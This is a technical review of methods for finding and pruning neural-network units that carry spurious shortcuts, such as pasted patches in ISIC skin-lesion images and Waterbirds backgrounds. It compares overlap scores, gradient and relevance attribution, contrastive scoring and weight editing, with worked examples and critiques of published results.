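The score for one image is |B ∩ L| / |B|. It ranges from 0, when none of the highlighted area is on the artifact, to 1, when all of it is. The method uses Grad-CAM to explain the unit's activation rather than the prediction, so the unit's weight d does not affect the score. If a unit is the average of an activation map, applying Grad-CAM to that layer returns the same map, rescaled.

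*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) defines a similar quantity, the share of a unit's active area that lies inside a label, and also the share of the label that the unit covers. IoU combines the two, while the spurious score uses only the first. Suppose a patch fills 5% of an image. A unit that is active on 1% of the image, all of it within the patch, has a spurious score of 1 and an IoU of 0.20. A second unit that is active on 20% of the image, including the whole patch, scores 0.25 on both measures. The spurious score therefore ranks the first unit far above the second, whereas IoU ranks it slightly below. The spurious score seems better for choosing units to prune, because a unit that covers the patch and much else probably has other uses.

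### The chance level

A spurious score means little unless we know how large the artifact is. If a unit's highlighted area has nothing to do with the artifact, each highlighted pixel has a probability m of falling inside the mask. Here m is the mask's share of that image, and it is also the expected score. A score of 0.7 is therefore far above chance for a patch that fills 5% of the image, but slightly below chance for a Waterbirds background that fills 75% of it.

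One way to correct for this is to use

(s − m) / (1 − m)

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for a unit that highlights only the artifact. A score of 0.7 becomes 0.68 for the patch and −0.20 for the background. Le and colleagues make no such correction. Their ResNet18 units score 0.45 on average on Waterbirds and range from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. If backgrounds do fill about three quarters of the images, most of these units focus on the bird more than chance would predict, including some that would count as fairly "spurious" on the uncorrected scale.

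An ISIC image without a patch has an empty mask, so every unit scores zero on it. The highest ISIC scores reach 0.8, which would be nearly impossible in a random sample where only 41% of images have a patch. The 50 images must therefore have mostly or all contained patches, so the score cannot distinguish units that respond only to patches from units that also respond to the lesion when there is no patch.

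### Pruning by the score

On ISIC, Le and colleagues treated units scoring above 0.7 as encoding the patch and set their weights in the final layer to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing the units. They did this with the original final layer and again with one fine-tuned on equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| ISIC classifier (ResNet18) | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Average |
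|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 | 84 |
| Pruned | 90 | 100 | 59 | 40 | 85 |
| Refitted | 81 | 99 | 75 | 51 | 84 |
| Pruned and refitted | 81 | 99 | 77 | 56 | 85 |

Pruning raised worst-group accuracy by three points without refitting and by five with it, which Le and colleagues take as evidence that turning off such units improves robustness. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch also rose by two points in each case, so a good part of the small gain probably came from predicting "malignant" more often. The accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch fell only from 20 points to 19 without refitting and from 24 to 21 with it, so the patch kept most of its influence.

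They also compared two methods that do not select units by score. Deep feature reweighting, which Ahsan and colleagues used as a baseline, retrains the final layer on balanced groups. In this comparison, it uses logistic regression tuned for group performance and sets many weights to exactly zero. PruSC keeps the trained weights frozen and learns a mask that specifies which of them to remove throughout the network.

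| Network and data set | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score | Final-layer weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ISIC | None | 37% | 0.40 | – |
| ResNet18, ISIC | Final layer retrained | 71% | 0.39 | 80% |
| ResNet18, ISIC | PruSC | 73% | 0.18 | 65% |
| ResNet18, Waterbirds | None | 46% | 0.45 | – |
| ResNet18, Waterbirds | Final layer retrained | 82% | 0.42 | 52% |
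| ViT-B/16, ISIC | None | 16% | 0.23 | – |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | Final layer retrained | 76% | 0.26 | 89% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | None | 66% | 0.14 | – |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | Final layer retrained | 86% | 0.14 | 37% |

Retraining the final layer nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on ISIC, yet the units it kept are about as focused on the patch as those it removed. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining improves how the classifier combines units but does not eliminate the shortcut features. They are right about the units, but this does not settle whether the classifier still relies on the patch. For example, if a patch raises one unit by 2.0 with d = 0.5 and another by 1.0 with d = −1.0, the artifact effect is zero because the two contributions cancel, but both units keep their high scores.

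PruSC reached about the same accuracy while more than halving the average score. Since it also removed 48% of the network's weights, it may have changed what the surviving units respond to as well as which units survived. Le and colleagues report accuracy only for the worst group, so their results don't show how much the accuracy gap between lesions with and without a patch narrowed.

They do report accuracy for all four groups after removing patch-encoding connections, which they found by learning a mask on the training data with the benign patch images left out. Removing these connections lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch to 49% and raised it to 45% on those with a patch, so the gap fell from 20 points to 4. On benign lesions, the pruned network scored 93% with or without a patch. (These figures come from their chart; the text gives 99% for the benign groups.) The method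 nearly removed the patch's influence without using any patch locations. Worst-group accuracy still rose only to 45%, which shows that it can stay low even when the artifact has little effect.

### An earlier ISIC network

Le and colleagues' 2023 study of ResNet50 shows how much can depend on the network and the pasted patches. Before retraining, accuracy on malignant ISIC lesions was 65.0% with an inserted patch and 64.4% without, so the patch had no visible effect on accuracy in that group. Retraining the final layer zeroed 96% of its weights on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without for both malignant lesions (98.6% compared with 85.8%) and benign lesions (95.8% compared with 77.7%).

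A patch that only pushed predictions towards "benign" could not help both classes. The classifier may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, because the balanced retraining data included malignant lesions with pasted patches. Le and colleagues still found some maps in which the retrained classifier highlighted the patch, and mixed neurons among those with large remaining weights. They identified the neuron types by looking at activation maps, so they give examples rather than counts.

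### Why pruning high-scoring units changed so little

Le and colleagues attribute the 37% to 40% result to not knowing how neurons interact, which prevents them from finding a complete set that encodes the patch. Several more specific explanations are compatible with theirs.

Many units score between 0.2 and 0.7 and respond mainly to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. A cut-off of 0.7 leaves all of these units unpruned, and together they could account for most of the artifact's effect. Other units may respond to the patch but still score low. Le and colleagues show a neuron that appears to follow the edge of the patch, so its highlighted area barely overlaps the mask.

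Because the score ignores d, the units above 0.7 may also have little effect on the prediction, and zeroing any with a negative d would offset the benefit of zeroing others. In the linear model behind NeuronTune, Zheng and colleagues also choose units by the sign of their artifact part, which an overlap score doesn't show.

The shortage of malignant training images also limits worst-group accuracy, but it cannot be the main explanation because the gap between lesions with and without a patch hardly changed. Le and colleagues do not report how many units scored above 0.7, which would help to choose between the other explanations. They also did not zero an equal number of low-scoring units for comparison.

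### Vision transformers

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into squares and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information across them. Le and colleagues found no clear set of patch units in it, and their histogram shows scores only from about 0.1 to 0.4. Yet its accuracy on the worst ISIC group was 16%, compared with 37% for ResNet18, which does not suggest that it relies on the patch less than ResNet18 does.

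They suggest that the scores are low because attention spreads each neuron's focus over the whole image. This fits ISIC, because an evenly spread heatmap would score about the patch's share of the image. It does not fit Waterbirds, where such a heatmap would score about 0.75 but the reported average is 0.14. Either these neurons focus strongly on the bird, or something else lowers the scores, such as images where the heatmap is empty and counts as zero.

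Attention also weakens the link between a position in a late layer and the same position in the image. When Le and colleagues traced attention from a square on the lesion, four of the twelve heads in one layer attended to the coloured patch. Information about the patch can therefore be stored at the lesion's position, where an overlap score would count it as a response to the lesion.

A network can use an artifact without having a unit that matches it. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by rotating a layer of AlexNet, replacing its 256 units with random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, yet the network makes the same predictions if the next layer undoes the rotation. Low overlap scores across a layer are therefore no evidence that the classifier does not use the artifact.

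### Masks, maps and artifacts without a location

Drawing masks by hand is slow, but they can be obtained in other ways. When the artifact is a patch pasted into clean images, the changed pixels are known exactly. Waterbirds was made from cut-out birds, so its masks already exist. A segmentation model can mask common objects. Grad-CAM masks like those of Tousi and colleagues require only image labels, but they mark whatever helped a classifier recognise defective images, which may include more than the defect.

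The method also needs units with spatial maps, so the heatmap for a dense-layer neuron has to come from an earlier layer. Even convolutional maps can be coarse. In a 7 × 7 map, each position covers about 2% of the image, so a patch that fills 5% spans only two or three positions, and interpolation blurs its outline. Zhou and colleagues note that enlarged maps may also be misaligned by a few pixels, which could matter for a thin ruler. They list two other limitations that apply here. A unit that detects something narrower than the concept gets a low IoU, as a detector of blue patches would if the mask covered patches of every colour. Scoring units one at a time also misses groups of units that represent the artifact only in combination.

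Some artifacts, such as blur, noise, overall brightness or a color tint, affect the whole image. If a camera gives all its photographs a yellow tint, the mask covers each photograph completely. Every unit that highlights anything in a tinted image then has a spurious score of 1, so the score can't rank them. IoU over the whole data set can still rank units, because it depends on how much of each unit's top 0.5% falls in tinted images. But this only compares activations on images with and without the artifact, much as Δ does, so the mask adds nothing.

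### Text descriptions in place of masks

A description of each unit in words can replace the mask, since one can then search the descriptions for the artifact's name. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method for this called MILAN. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. A captioning model, trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units, then proposes descriptions d for this set of regions E. MILAN chooses the one with the highest value of

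log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that would fit almost any unit.

In the paper's shortcut test, the researchers trained ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs, with the correct class name written in the top-left corner of half the training images. Accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. Of the 1,024 units they examined, 300 had MILAN descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter".

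The researchers removed each of the 300 text units on its own, measured the drop in accuracy on validation images, and then zeroed units cumulatively, starting with those whose removal did the least damage. Zeroing 13 of the 300 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which closes a little under half of the gap. Sorting all units the same way, without using the descriptions, raised it by less than one point. This comparison is a better control than most pruning studies have, and it shows that the descriptions helped.

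However, the 4.9-point gain depends on using the misleading test images to choose how many units to zero. When the researchers instead stopped where validation accuracy began its permanent decline, they zeroed 8 units and gained 3.1 points. The order of removal may also have spared the text units that the classifier relied on most. The validation images, like the training images, have correct written labels, so a unit that the classifier uses to read them should help validation accuracy. Removing it would lower that accuracy, so it comes late in the order.

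Descriptions can also be wrong. MILAN labeled a unit that responds to several kinds of objects "noodle dishes", and it sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the marked region, which is a serious problem when the artifact is part of the surroundings. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on one set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks. Skin photographs would be an example. Even an accurate description may cover only a unit's strongest responses. Descriptions from *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), another method, fit the top 0.1% of images by activation quite well, but the top 1% and 5% often showed rather different things. A more recent method, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), discards images on which a unit's activation is not well above its median. Varying that limit from 4 to 12 barely affected the quality of its descriptions, but this tests only how to select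 strong responses, not what the unit does at lower levels.

Generated images offer another way to identify a unit without a mask. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used an image generator to alter real photographs so that a chosen neuron became more or less active, while keeping the main object nearly unchanged. Raising the activation of a neuron linked to fiddler crabs added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for a neuron linked to prairie chickens. The classifier's confidence changed sharply along with the background, so the background affects the prediction. But changing the image may also change other neurons that respond to sand, so the experiment does not isolate the chosen neuron's contribution.

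## Scoring units by gradients and relevance

Attribution methods try to account for how the rest of the network uses a unit's response, which activation differences and overlap scores leave out. In the last layer, a unit's contribution to the margin is exactly dF, so no estimation is needed. In earlier layers the contribution has to be estimated, and attribution methods differ in how they estimate it.

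### Gradient times activation

The gradient of the margin with respect to a unit's activation, g, is the rate at which the margin changes when the activation changes slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, lowering the activation from a to zero would lower the margin by g × a. So

M(a) − M(0) ≈ g × a

where M(a) is the margin with the unit at its actual value and M(0) is the margin with the unit at zero. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the margin as a straight line in a. For a convolutional unit, one multiplies g by a at each position of the activation map and adds up the products. In the last layer of a network that averages a 7 × 7 map, the gradient at each position is d/49, so the sum is dF and the estimate is exact.

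The main advantage of scoring units by gradients is speed. Zeroing 512 units one at a time takes 512 extra passes through the network for each image. One forward pass and one backward pass provide the activations and gradients needed to score every unit in every layer.

The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong, though. Suppose a unit with a = 3 feeds a single later unit, which outputs max(0, a − 2) and has d = 1. The later unit outputs 1, so zeroing the first unit lowers the margin by 1. But g = 1 at a = 3, so the estimate is 3. The estimate can also be too low. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, gradually shrank the weights of individual neurons to zero in a small image classifier. For some neurons, the gradient started low and rose sharply as the weights shrank, so the starting gradient understated the effect of removing them.

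### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the gradient at many points between a reference value and the actual value. In the example above, g is 0 while a rises from 0 to 2, then 1 while it rises from 2 to 3. Multiplying each small change in a by the gradient at that point and adding up the products gives 1, the correct answer.

Yvinec and colleagues used a version of this to compress ResNet-56, which sorts photographs into ten classes. After they removed 85% of its parameters without retraining, accuracy was 92.8% with the integrated score and 90.3% with the simple product of weight size and gradient size. When they removed 90%, accuracy was 85.4% with the integrated score and 10.0%, which is chance, with the product. Their scores use only the sizes of the gradients, which is enough to find units that do almost nothing, but repairing a shortcut also requires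 knowing whether a unit raises or lowers a class's score.

Integrating over one unit at a time needs a separate series of passes for each unit, which costs more than simply zeroing it. The usual solution is to change the whole image instead. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, set out this version for internal units, known as conductance. It blends a reference image, often plain black, into the actual image x, and computes for each unit

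conductance = ∫₀¹ g(t) × (da/dt) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the actual image, g(t) is the unit's gradient at t, and da/dt is the rate of change of its activation. Computing conductance typically takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image. If the whole computation passes through a layer, the conductances of its units add up to the difference in output between the two images.

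This property is most useful when the reference is a clean version of the same image. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) accumulates attribution between a corrupted input and a clean one, and proves that the scores in every layer add up to the same change in prediction. If the two inputs are a lesion photograph with and without a pasted patch, that change is the patch's effect on the prediction, and conductance divides it among the units of each layer. In the last layer, each unit's share is d times its change in F, so the average share is dΔ.

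However, a unit's share is not the same as the effect of zeroing that unit. All the units change together along the path, so when several jointly cause a change, conductance splits the credit among them.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit hands its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, give the rule as

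Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of the later unit, aᵢwᵢⱼ is what the earlier unit sends it, and zⱼ is its total input. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 receives 2.0 from one unit and 1.0 from another, they get 0.4 and 0.2. An earlier unit's relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the later units. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except that any constants added in a layer absorb some of it.

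In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, this basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. If the two methods agree for the later units, each Rⱼ is that unit's activation times its gradient gⱼ. An active ReLU unit outputs its total input zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ equals gⱼ. Inactive later units pass back nothing under either method. The earlier unit's score is therefore aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active later units, which is its activation times its gradient.

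The difference comes from modified rules. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes the ε-rule as widely recognised as effective for pruning. The rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which reduces the scores when large inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with g = 1 receives 5.0 and −4.9, so that it outputs 0.1. The basic rule scores the two sources 5.0 and −4.9, but the ε-rule with ε = 0.4 scores them 1.0 and −0.98. This makes the ranking less noisy but moves the scores away from the effect of zeroing, since zeroing the first source would remove a large positive input.

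| Method | Cost per image | Sum of the scores in a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing each unit | One forward pass per unit | No fixed total |
| Gradient × activation | One forward and one backward pass | No fixed total |
| Conductance | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Change in output from the reference image |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass | The output, less what constants and ε absorb |

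### Output, reference point and averaging

The choice of which output to attribute can matter as much as the choice of method. A unit with a weight of 1.0 towards "benign" and 0.9 towards "malignant" contributes heavily to the "benign" logit but hardly affects the decision, because its d is only 0.1. Attributing the margin between the two logits avoids this problem.

Attributing the predicted probability p creates a different problem. Its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so an average over images gives an image at the first margin about 38 times as much weight as one at the second. The images on which a shortcut works best may therefore contribute little to the average. This probably applies to Le and colleagues' ResNet18, which correctly classified nearly all benign lesions with a patch.

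Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, shows that scoring units on a saturated output can make pruning much less accurate. The study scored attention heads in small language models that write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem. The reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it as the final answer, so the model assigns it a probability of almost 1 and removing a head hardly changes the loss. In two models, pruning the heads that scored lowest on the final answer left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning by scores on the reasoning text. Results for two larger models were inconclusive. Mishra measured the scores by removing each head's contribution, not by gradients, so a better attribution method would not have fixed them.

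The reference point determines whether the score covers a unit's whole contribution or only what the artifact adds. Suppose one last-layer unit averages 3.0 on clean images and 3.5 on patch images, with d = 0.4, and another averages 0 and 1.0, with d = 0.5. On patch images, they contribute 1.4 and 0.5 relative to zero, but 0.2 and 0.5 relative to their clean values. Zero is the right reference for predicting how pruning changes the margin on patch images, while the clean value isolates the part of that change due to the patch.

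A black reference image is usually a poor choice for artifacts. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that black pixels then get no attribution, because they do not differ from the reference. This would hide the contribution of a ruler's black markings, for example. Some methods average over several references or use training images instead.

The last step is to combine each unit's scores across images. Averaging signed scores lets positive and negative contributions cancel, which averaging absolute values prevents. A unit that contributes +1 on half of the patch images and −1 on the other half has a signed average of 0 but an average absolute value of 1. The signed average is the right one for predicting a change in the average margin, but such a unit can still matter for individual predictions. Activation and gradient also need to be multiplied for each image before averaging. A unit might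 be active on some images and have a large gradient on others, and multiplying the two averages would then overstate its contribution.

### Subtracting the contribution on clean images

Plain attribution on artifact images gives high scores to whatever supports the prediction, including core features. For example, a last-layer lesion unit might average 1.0 on benign lesions, with or without a patch, and have d = 2.0. A patch detector might average 0.5 on patch images and 0 elsewhere, with d = 1.2. On benign images with a patch, the lesion unit contributes 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 and the patch detector contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Pruning the highest-scoring units first would therefore remove the lesion unit before the patch detector.

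Contrastive attribution subtracts each unit's attribution on clean images. If the clean images are also benign, the lesion unit scores 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 and the patch detector still scores 0.6. There is a good reason for using this particular difference. Zeroing a unit changes the average margin both with and without the patch, so it reduces the artifact effect by

(effect of zeroing on patch images) − (effect of zeroing on clean images)

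Replacing each term with its first-order estimate gives the average of g × a on patch images minus the average on clean images. When the patches are inserted, contrastive attribution therefore estimates the same quantity that the measured ranking uses.

In the last layer, the score is exactly dΔ, so it has the same problems with mismatched images as Δ. If the clean set contains all the ISIC training images without a patch, the lesion unit's Δ is 0.20 and its contrastive score is 0.4, not far below the patch detector's 0.6. In earlier layers, the score can also pick up units that Δ misses. When the patch activates a later unit, the gradients of the units that feed it change, and so do their contributions, even if their activations stay the same.

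Without artifact labels, one has to find the two sets of images another way. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups images by clustering their relevance maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that the method works poorly when features are complex or some groups are very small, and both are common in shortcut problems.

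Recent work applies the same idea to unwanted behaviour in language models. Hatefi and colleagues prune the components whose average relevance on toxic samples most exceeds their average relevance on general text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score each weight by its value times its gradient, the same first-order estimate applied to a weight instead of an activation. They consider for pruning only weights that push towards harmful responses, and spare any that rank highly on ordinary tasks.

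Subtracting a component's score on ordinary tasks from its score on the unwanted behaviour can lead to different pruning choices than sparing components that matter for ordinary tasks. Suppose one component scores 5 on the unwanted behaviour and 4 on ordinary tasks, while another scores 0.9 and 0. Subtraction ranks the first higher for pruning (1 against 0.9), even though removing it would do a lot of harm to ordinary tasks. A rule that spares important components would keep the first and prune the second. The sparing rule seems safer for a classifier with mixed units, like the ISIC neurons that respond to both patch and lesion, though it may leave much of the shortcut in place.

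Orgad and colleagues pruned only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters. This greatly reduced harmful responses, even under attacks that normally get around a model's refusals, and mostly preserved performance on other tasks. Pruning the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that the ranking matters. But the method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so its success depends on how the network stores the target behaviour.

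Contrastive scores can also be too noisy to use. Mishra tried to find heads that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting their general importance. The difference was no larger than the noise, and protecting the heads chosen this way worked worse than protecting those with high general importance. Inserting the artifact into clean images should reduce this noise, as it does for Δ.

### Restricting attribution to the artifact's region

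A mask offers another way to separate the artifact from the core feature. Lundstrom and colleagues restrict conductance to a chosen region S of the image by counting only the changes in a unit's activation that come from pixels in that region:

regional conductance = ∫₀¹ g(t) × Σ(∂a/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ′) dt, summed over pixels i in S

Here xᵢ is a pixel's actual value and xᵢ′ is its value in the reference image. Computing every derivative separately would be slow, so at each step the method changes all the pixels in the region slightly at once and records how much each unit's activation changes.

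Unlike an overlap score, this score does not require the unit's activation map to line up with the mask, so it can be high for a unit that follows the edge of a patch, or for a transformer unit that stores information about the patch at the lesion's position. If the reference is the same photograph without the patch, the restriction to the patch is automatic, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero everywhere else.

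They tested the method on ResNet-152, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test image showed two traffic lights, and they drew a box around the one on the right. They then ranked the units in one convolutional layer in two ways, by conductance for the whole image and by conductance for the box, and zeroed the top 1% of each ranking:

| Units zeroed | Confidence in the prediction | Pixel attribution afterwards |
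|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9809 | Mostly in or near the box |
| Top 1%, whole image | 0.9391 | Scattered |
| Top 1%, box only | 0.9958 | Moved to the left traffic light |

With the regional ranking, confidence stayed high until they had pruned about half of the units, but with the global ranking it soon collapsed. This suggests that the regional ranking found units tied to the right-hand light while leaving the network able to recognise the other one. However, this result comes from a single image, and both traffic lights are core features. The shift from right to left also relies on integrated gradients, the method used to choose the units. A test on a shortcut would need to show that pruning reduces the artifact's effect over many images.

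### Units that push the other way

Ranking units by the magnitude of their contributions ignores the sign, so the top-ranked units can include some whose removal reduces the artifact effect and others whose removal increases it.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, had the same sign problem when trying to locate demographic bias in language models, although they scored neurons by activation difference rather than attribution. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim". For each neuron, they took the absolute difference in mean activation between the two prompts and averaged it over the pairs. They then zeroed the neurons that scored highest for religion and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The test scores are percentages, and a positive score means that answers lean towards the stereotype.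 Ambiguous questions are those whose text does not settle the answer.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

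In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowered one kind of bias and raised the other, while zeroing 40 raised both. In the larger model, zeroing five raised both slightly, while zeroing 20 sharply reduced one and reversed the other. Martra and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the unsigned score, which selects both neurons that push towards the stereotype and neurons that push away from it. This is plausible, but they report no runs that zeroed random neurons, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

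The one neuron zeroed in Llama-3.2-1B scored 32% higher than the next neuron, yet removing it only moved overall bias on ambiguous questions from 1.70 to 1.82. The paper concludes that a redundant system compensates for its loss. A simpler possibility is that this neuron responds strongly to religion but has little influence on the answer, like a unit with a large Δ and a small d.

One proposal is to use prompts where we know in advance which one produces the biased response, so that the score can have a sign. This would help, but a unit's influence on the output also has a sign, so the score should use the sign of the product of that influence and the activation change.

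They contrast their results with those of *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which used integrated gradients to find neurons that raise the probability of a stereotyped completion in BERT, an older language model. This method selected about 1 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype in the four pretrained versions, while scoring neurons by activation alone selected 5 to 88. Zeroing the neurons selected by integrated gradients made the models less confident in the stereotyped completions. The average ratios for the rise in perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, were between 1.71 and 2.34 for these completions and between 1.30 and 2.03 for unrelated prompts, so the effect was less selective than the small number of neurons might suggest. The two studies also differ in their models and measures of bias, so it's unclear how much of the contrast is due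 to the sign.

### Components of the last layer in ImageNet models

Attribution can also help find shortcuts that nobody has labelled. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) computed the exact contribution of each last-layer unit to the logit of each ImageNet class for all the training images. For each class, they then applied principal component analysis to these contributions to find the combinations of units that vary most from image to image. The logit is then a constant plus the sum of these components' contributions.

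People inspected ten components per class, which took about 13 hours in total. They found 322 components in 230 classes that responded mainly to something other than the class itself. One component for "hummingbird" detects bird feeders, and photographs of a feeder with no bird made several models predict "hummingbird".

An earlier method ranked single units by their average contribution to each class, and its top five units for "hummingbird" did not reveal the feeder. Averaging is a likely reason, since the feeder appears in only 15% of the training images. A unit that contributes 2.0 on those images and nothing elsewhere averages 0.3, less than a unit that contributes 0.5 on every image. Neuhaus and colleagues add that the top units often show similar groups of images, whereas the components must differ from one another. With labels for the feeder, contrastive attribution would also have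 solved the averaging problem.

Their repair, SpuFix, removes a component's contribution when it is positive and keeps it when it is negative. They tested it on 100 artifacts, using 75 photographs of each that did not show the class object. They measured the probability that a real image of the class gets a higher score than an image of the artifact alone. For the network they had used to find the components, this probability rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Gains were smaller for stronger models, for example from 0.882 to 0.907 for one and from 0.921 to 0.927 for another. These results support using attribution to find a shortcut, but they do not show that zeroing a few units would remove it, because each component combines many units.

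### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one last-layer weight per class. To choose it, they:

1. Copy the classifier and train a new final layer to recognise the artifact, such as the background in Waterbirds, leaving the rest of the copy unchanged.
2. For each connection to the artifact's output, add up the activations over the artifact images and, separately, the sizes of the loss gradients.
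3. Multiply the two sums, then scale the product to favour connections whose activations are concentrated in few classes and whose gradients are spread over many.
4. Take the connection with the highest score and edit the corresponding weight in the original classifier.

If w is the old weight and Q is the sum of the squares of the other weights for that class, the full edit replaces w with −(Q + 1)/w. A partial edit replaces w with r times the new value plus (1 − r) times the old value.

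Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on a set of cats and dogs photographed with different objects. These are large gains for such a small change. The paper says the method needs no group labels, but it chooses r by checking whether a different group has become the worst, which seems to require labels for at least some images.

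The edit reverses the sign of the weight, so it is not a form of pruning. With Q = 1.75, a weight of w = 0.5 becomes −5.5 under the full edit and −0.28 under an edit with r = 0.13. The unit then lowers the score of the class it used to support, so it can offset the contributions of other units that detect the same background. The gains therefore don't show that one unit was responsible for most of the shortcut, or that zeroing it would have worked as well.

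The way they choose the weight is also only partly like attribution, because the gradients come from the copy. They reflect how useful a unit is for recognising the background, not how the original classifier uses it to tell birds apart. Shared features also caused problems. When the task was to separate odd from even digits, the method could remove every digit except 3. Hakemi and colleagues suspect this is because 3 has no features that 8 lacks.

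### Where the estimates fail

Saturation can occur inside the network as well as at the output. Suppose two units both detect the patch, and a later stage adds their activations but caps the total at 1. If each unit outputs 1, the total of 2 exceeds the cap, so both gradients are zero and gradient times activation gives each unit a score of 0. Zeroing either unit alone changes nothing, as these scores suggest, but zeroing both removes the whole contribution. Integrating the gradients from zero gives each unit 0.5, which correctly marks both as relevant although neither matters alone. Relevance propagation with the basic rule also gives both units a score of 0 if ReLU units implement the cap.

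Inactive units cause other errors. A unit with an activation of zero scores zero, which is correct for that image because zeroing the unit would change nothing. However, plain attribution on patch images therefore misses any "malignant" detector that the patch silences, while contrastive attribution finds it through the clean images. A later inactive unit is harder to deal with. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, 2 − a), where a is the earlier unit's activation. If a = 3, the later unit's output and gradient are both 0, so the estimate for the earlier unit is 0, even though zeroing the earlier unit would raise the later one's output to 2.

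Interactions also mean that the scores of single units may not add up to the effect of removing them together. They do in the last layer, where the margin is a sum, but not necessarily in earlier layers. Mishra tested this by removing neurons from a language model with about 250,000 of them and measuring the effects. The effects of single neurons were too small to measure reliably, and their rankings on two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78. In 45 of 50 such groups, the effect of removing the whole group had the opposite sign to the sum of the single effects.

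Mishra takes the disagreement in sign as evidence that the neurons' effects cancel. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sum of 100 effects that are each too small to measure may be mostly error. A unit in a small image classifier is one of hundreds in its layer, not thousands, so its effect should be easier to measure.

Components can also depend on one another. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, report that when a fast gradient-based method keeps only a small part of a language model, it discards attention heads that work together with others. Removing one unit changes the gradients and relevance of those that remain, so a ranking computed once becomes less accurate as pruning proceeds. Yvinec and colleagues therefore recompute the scores in a layer after every removal. For a shortcut spread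 over many units, recomputing loses some of attribution's speed advantage, but it can reveal a backup detector that scored zero while its duplicate was active.

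## Testing a ranking by removing units

Activation differences, mask overlap and attribution are proxies for how much less the artifact changes the prediction when a unit is removed. They take less computation than removing units one at a time, but in a layer with a few hundred units, one can run that experiment and use the results to check the scores. The results depend on what one measures, what replaces the removed unit, and which images one uses.

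### The artifact effect and a unit's causal share

Start with clean images and insert the artifact into each, so that every image has a partner that differs only in the artifact. If M is the margin, the artifact effect is

T = average of (M with the artifact − M without it)

Then remove one unit, run both versions of every image again, and call the new average T′. The unit's causal share is

causal share = T − T′

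The share is positive if removing the unit weakens the artifact's influence and negative if removing it strengthens that influence.

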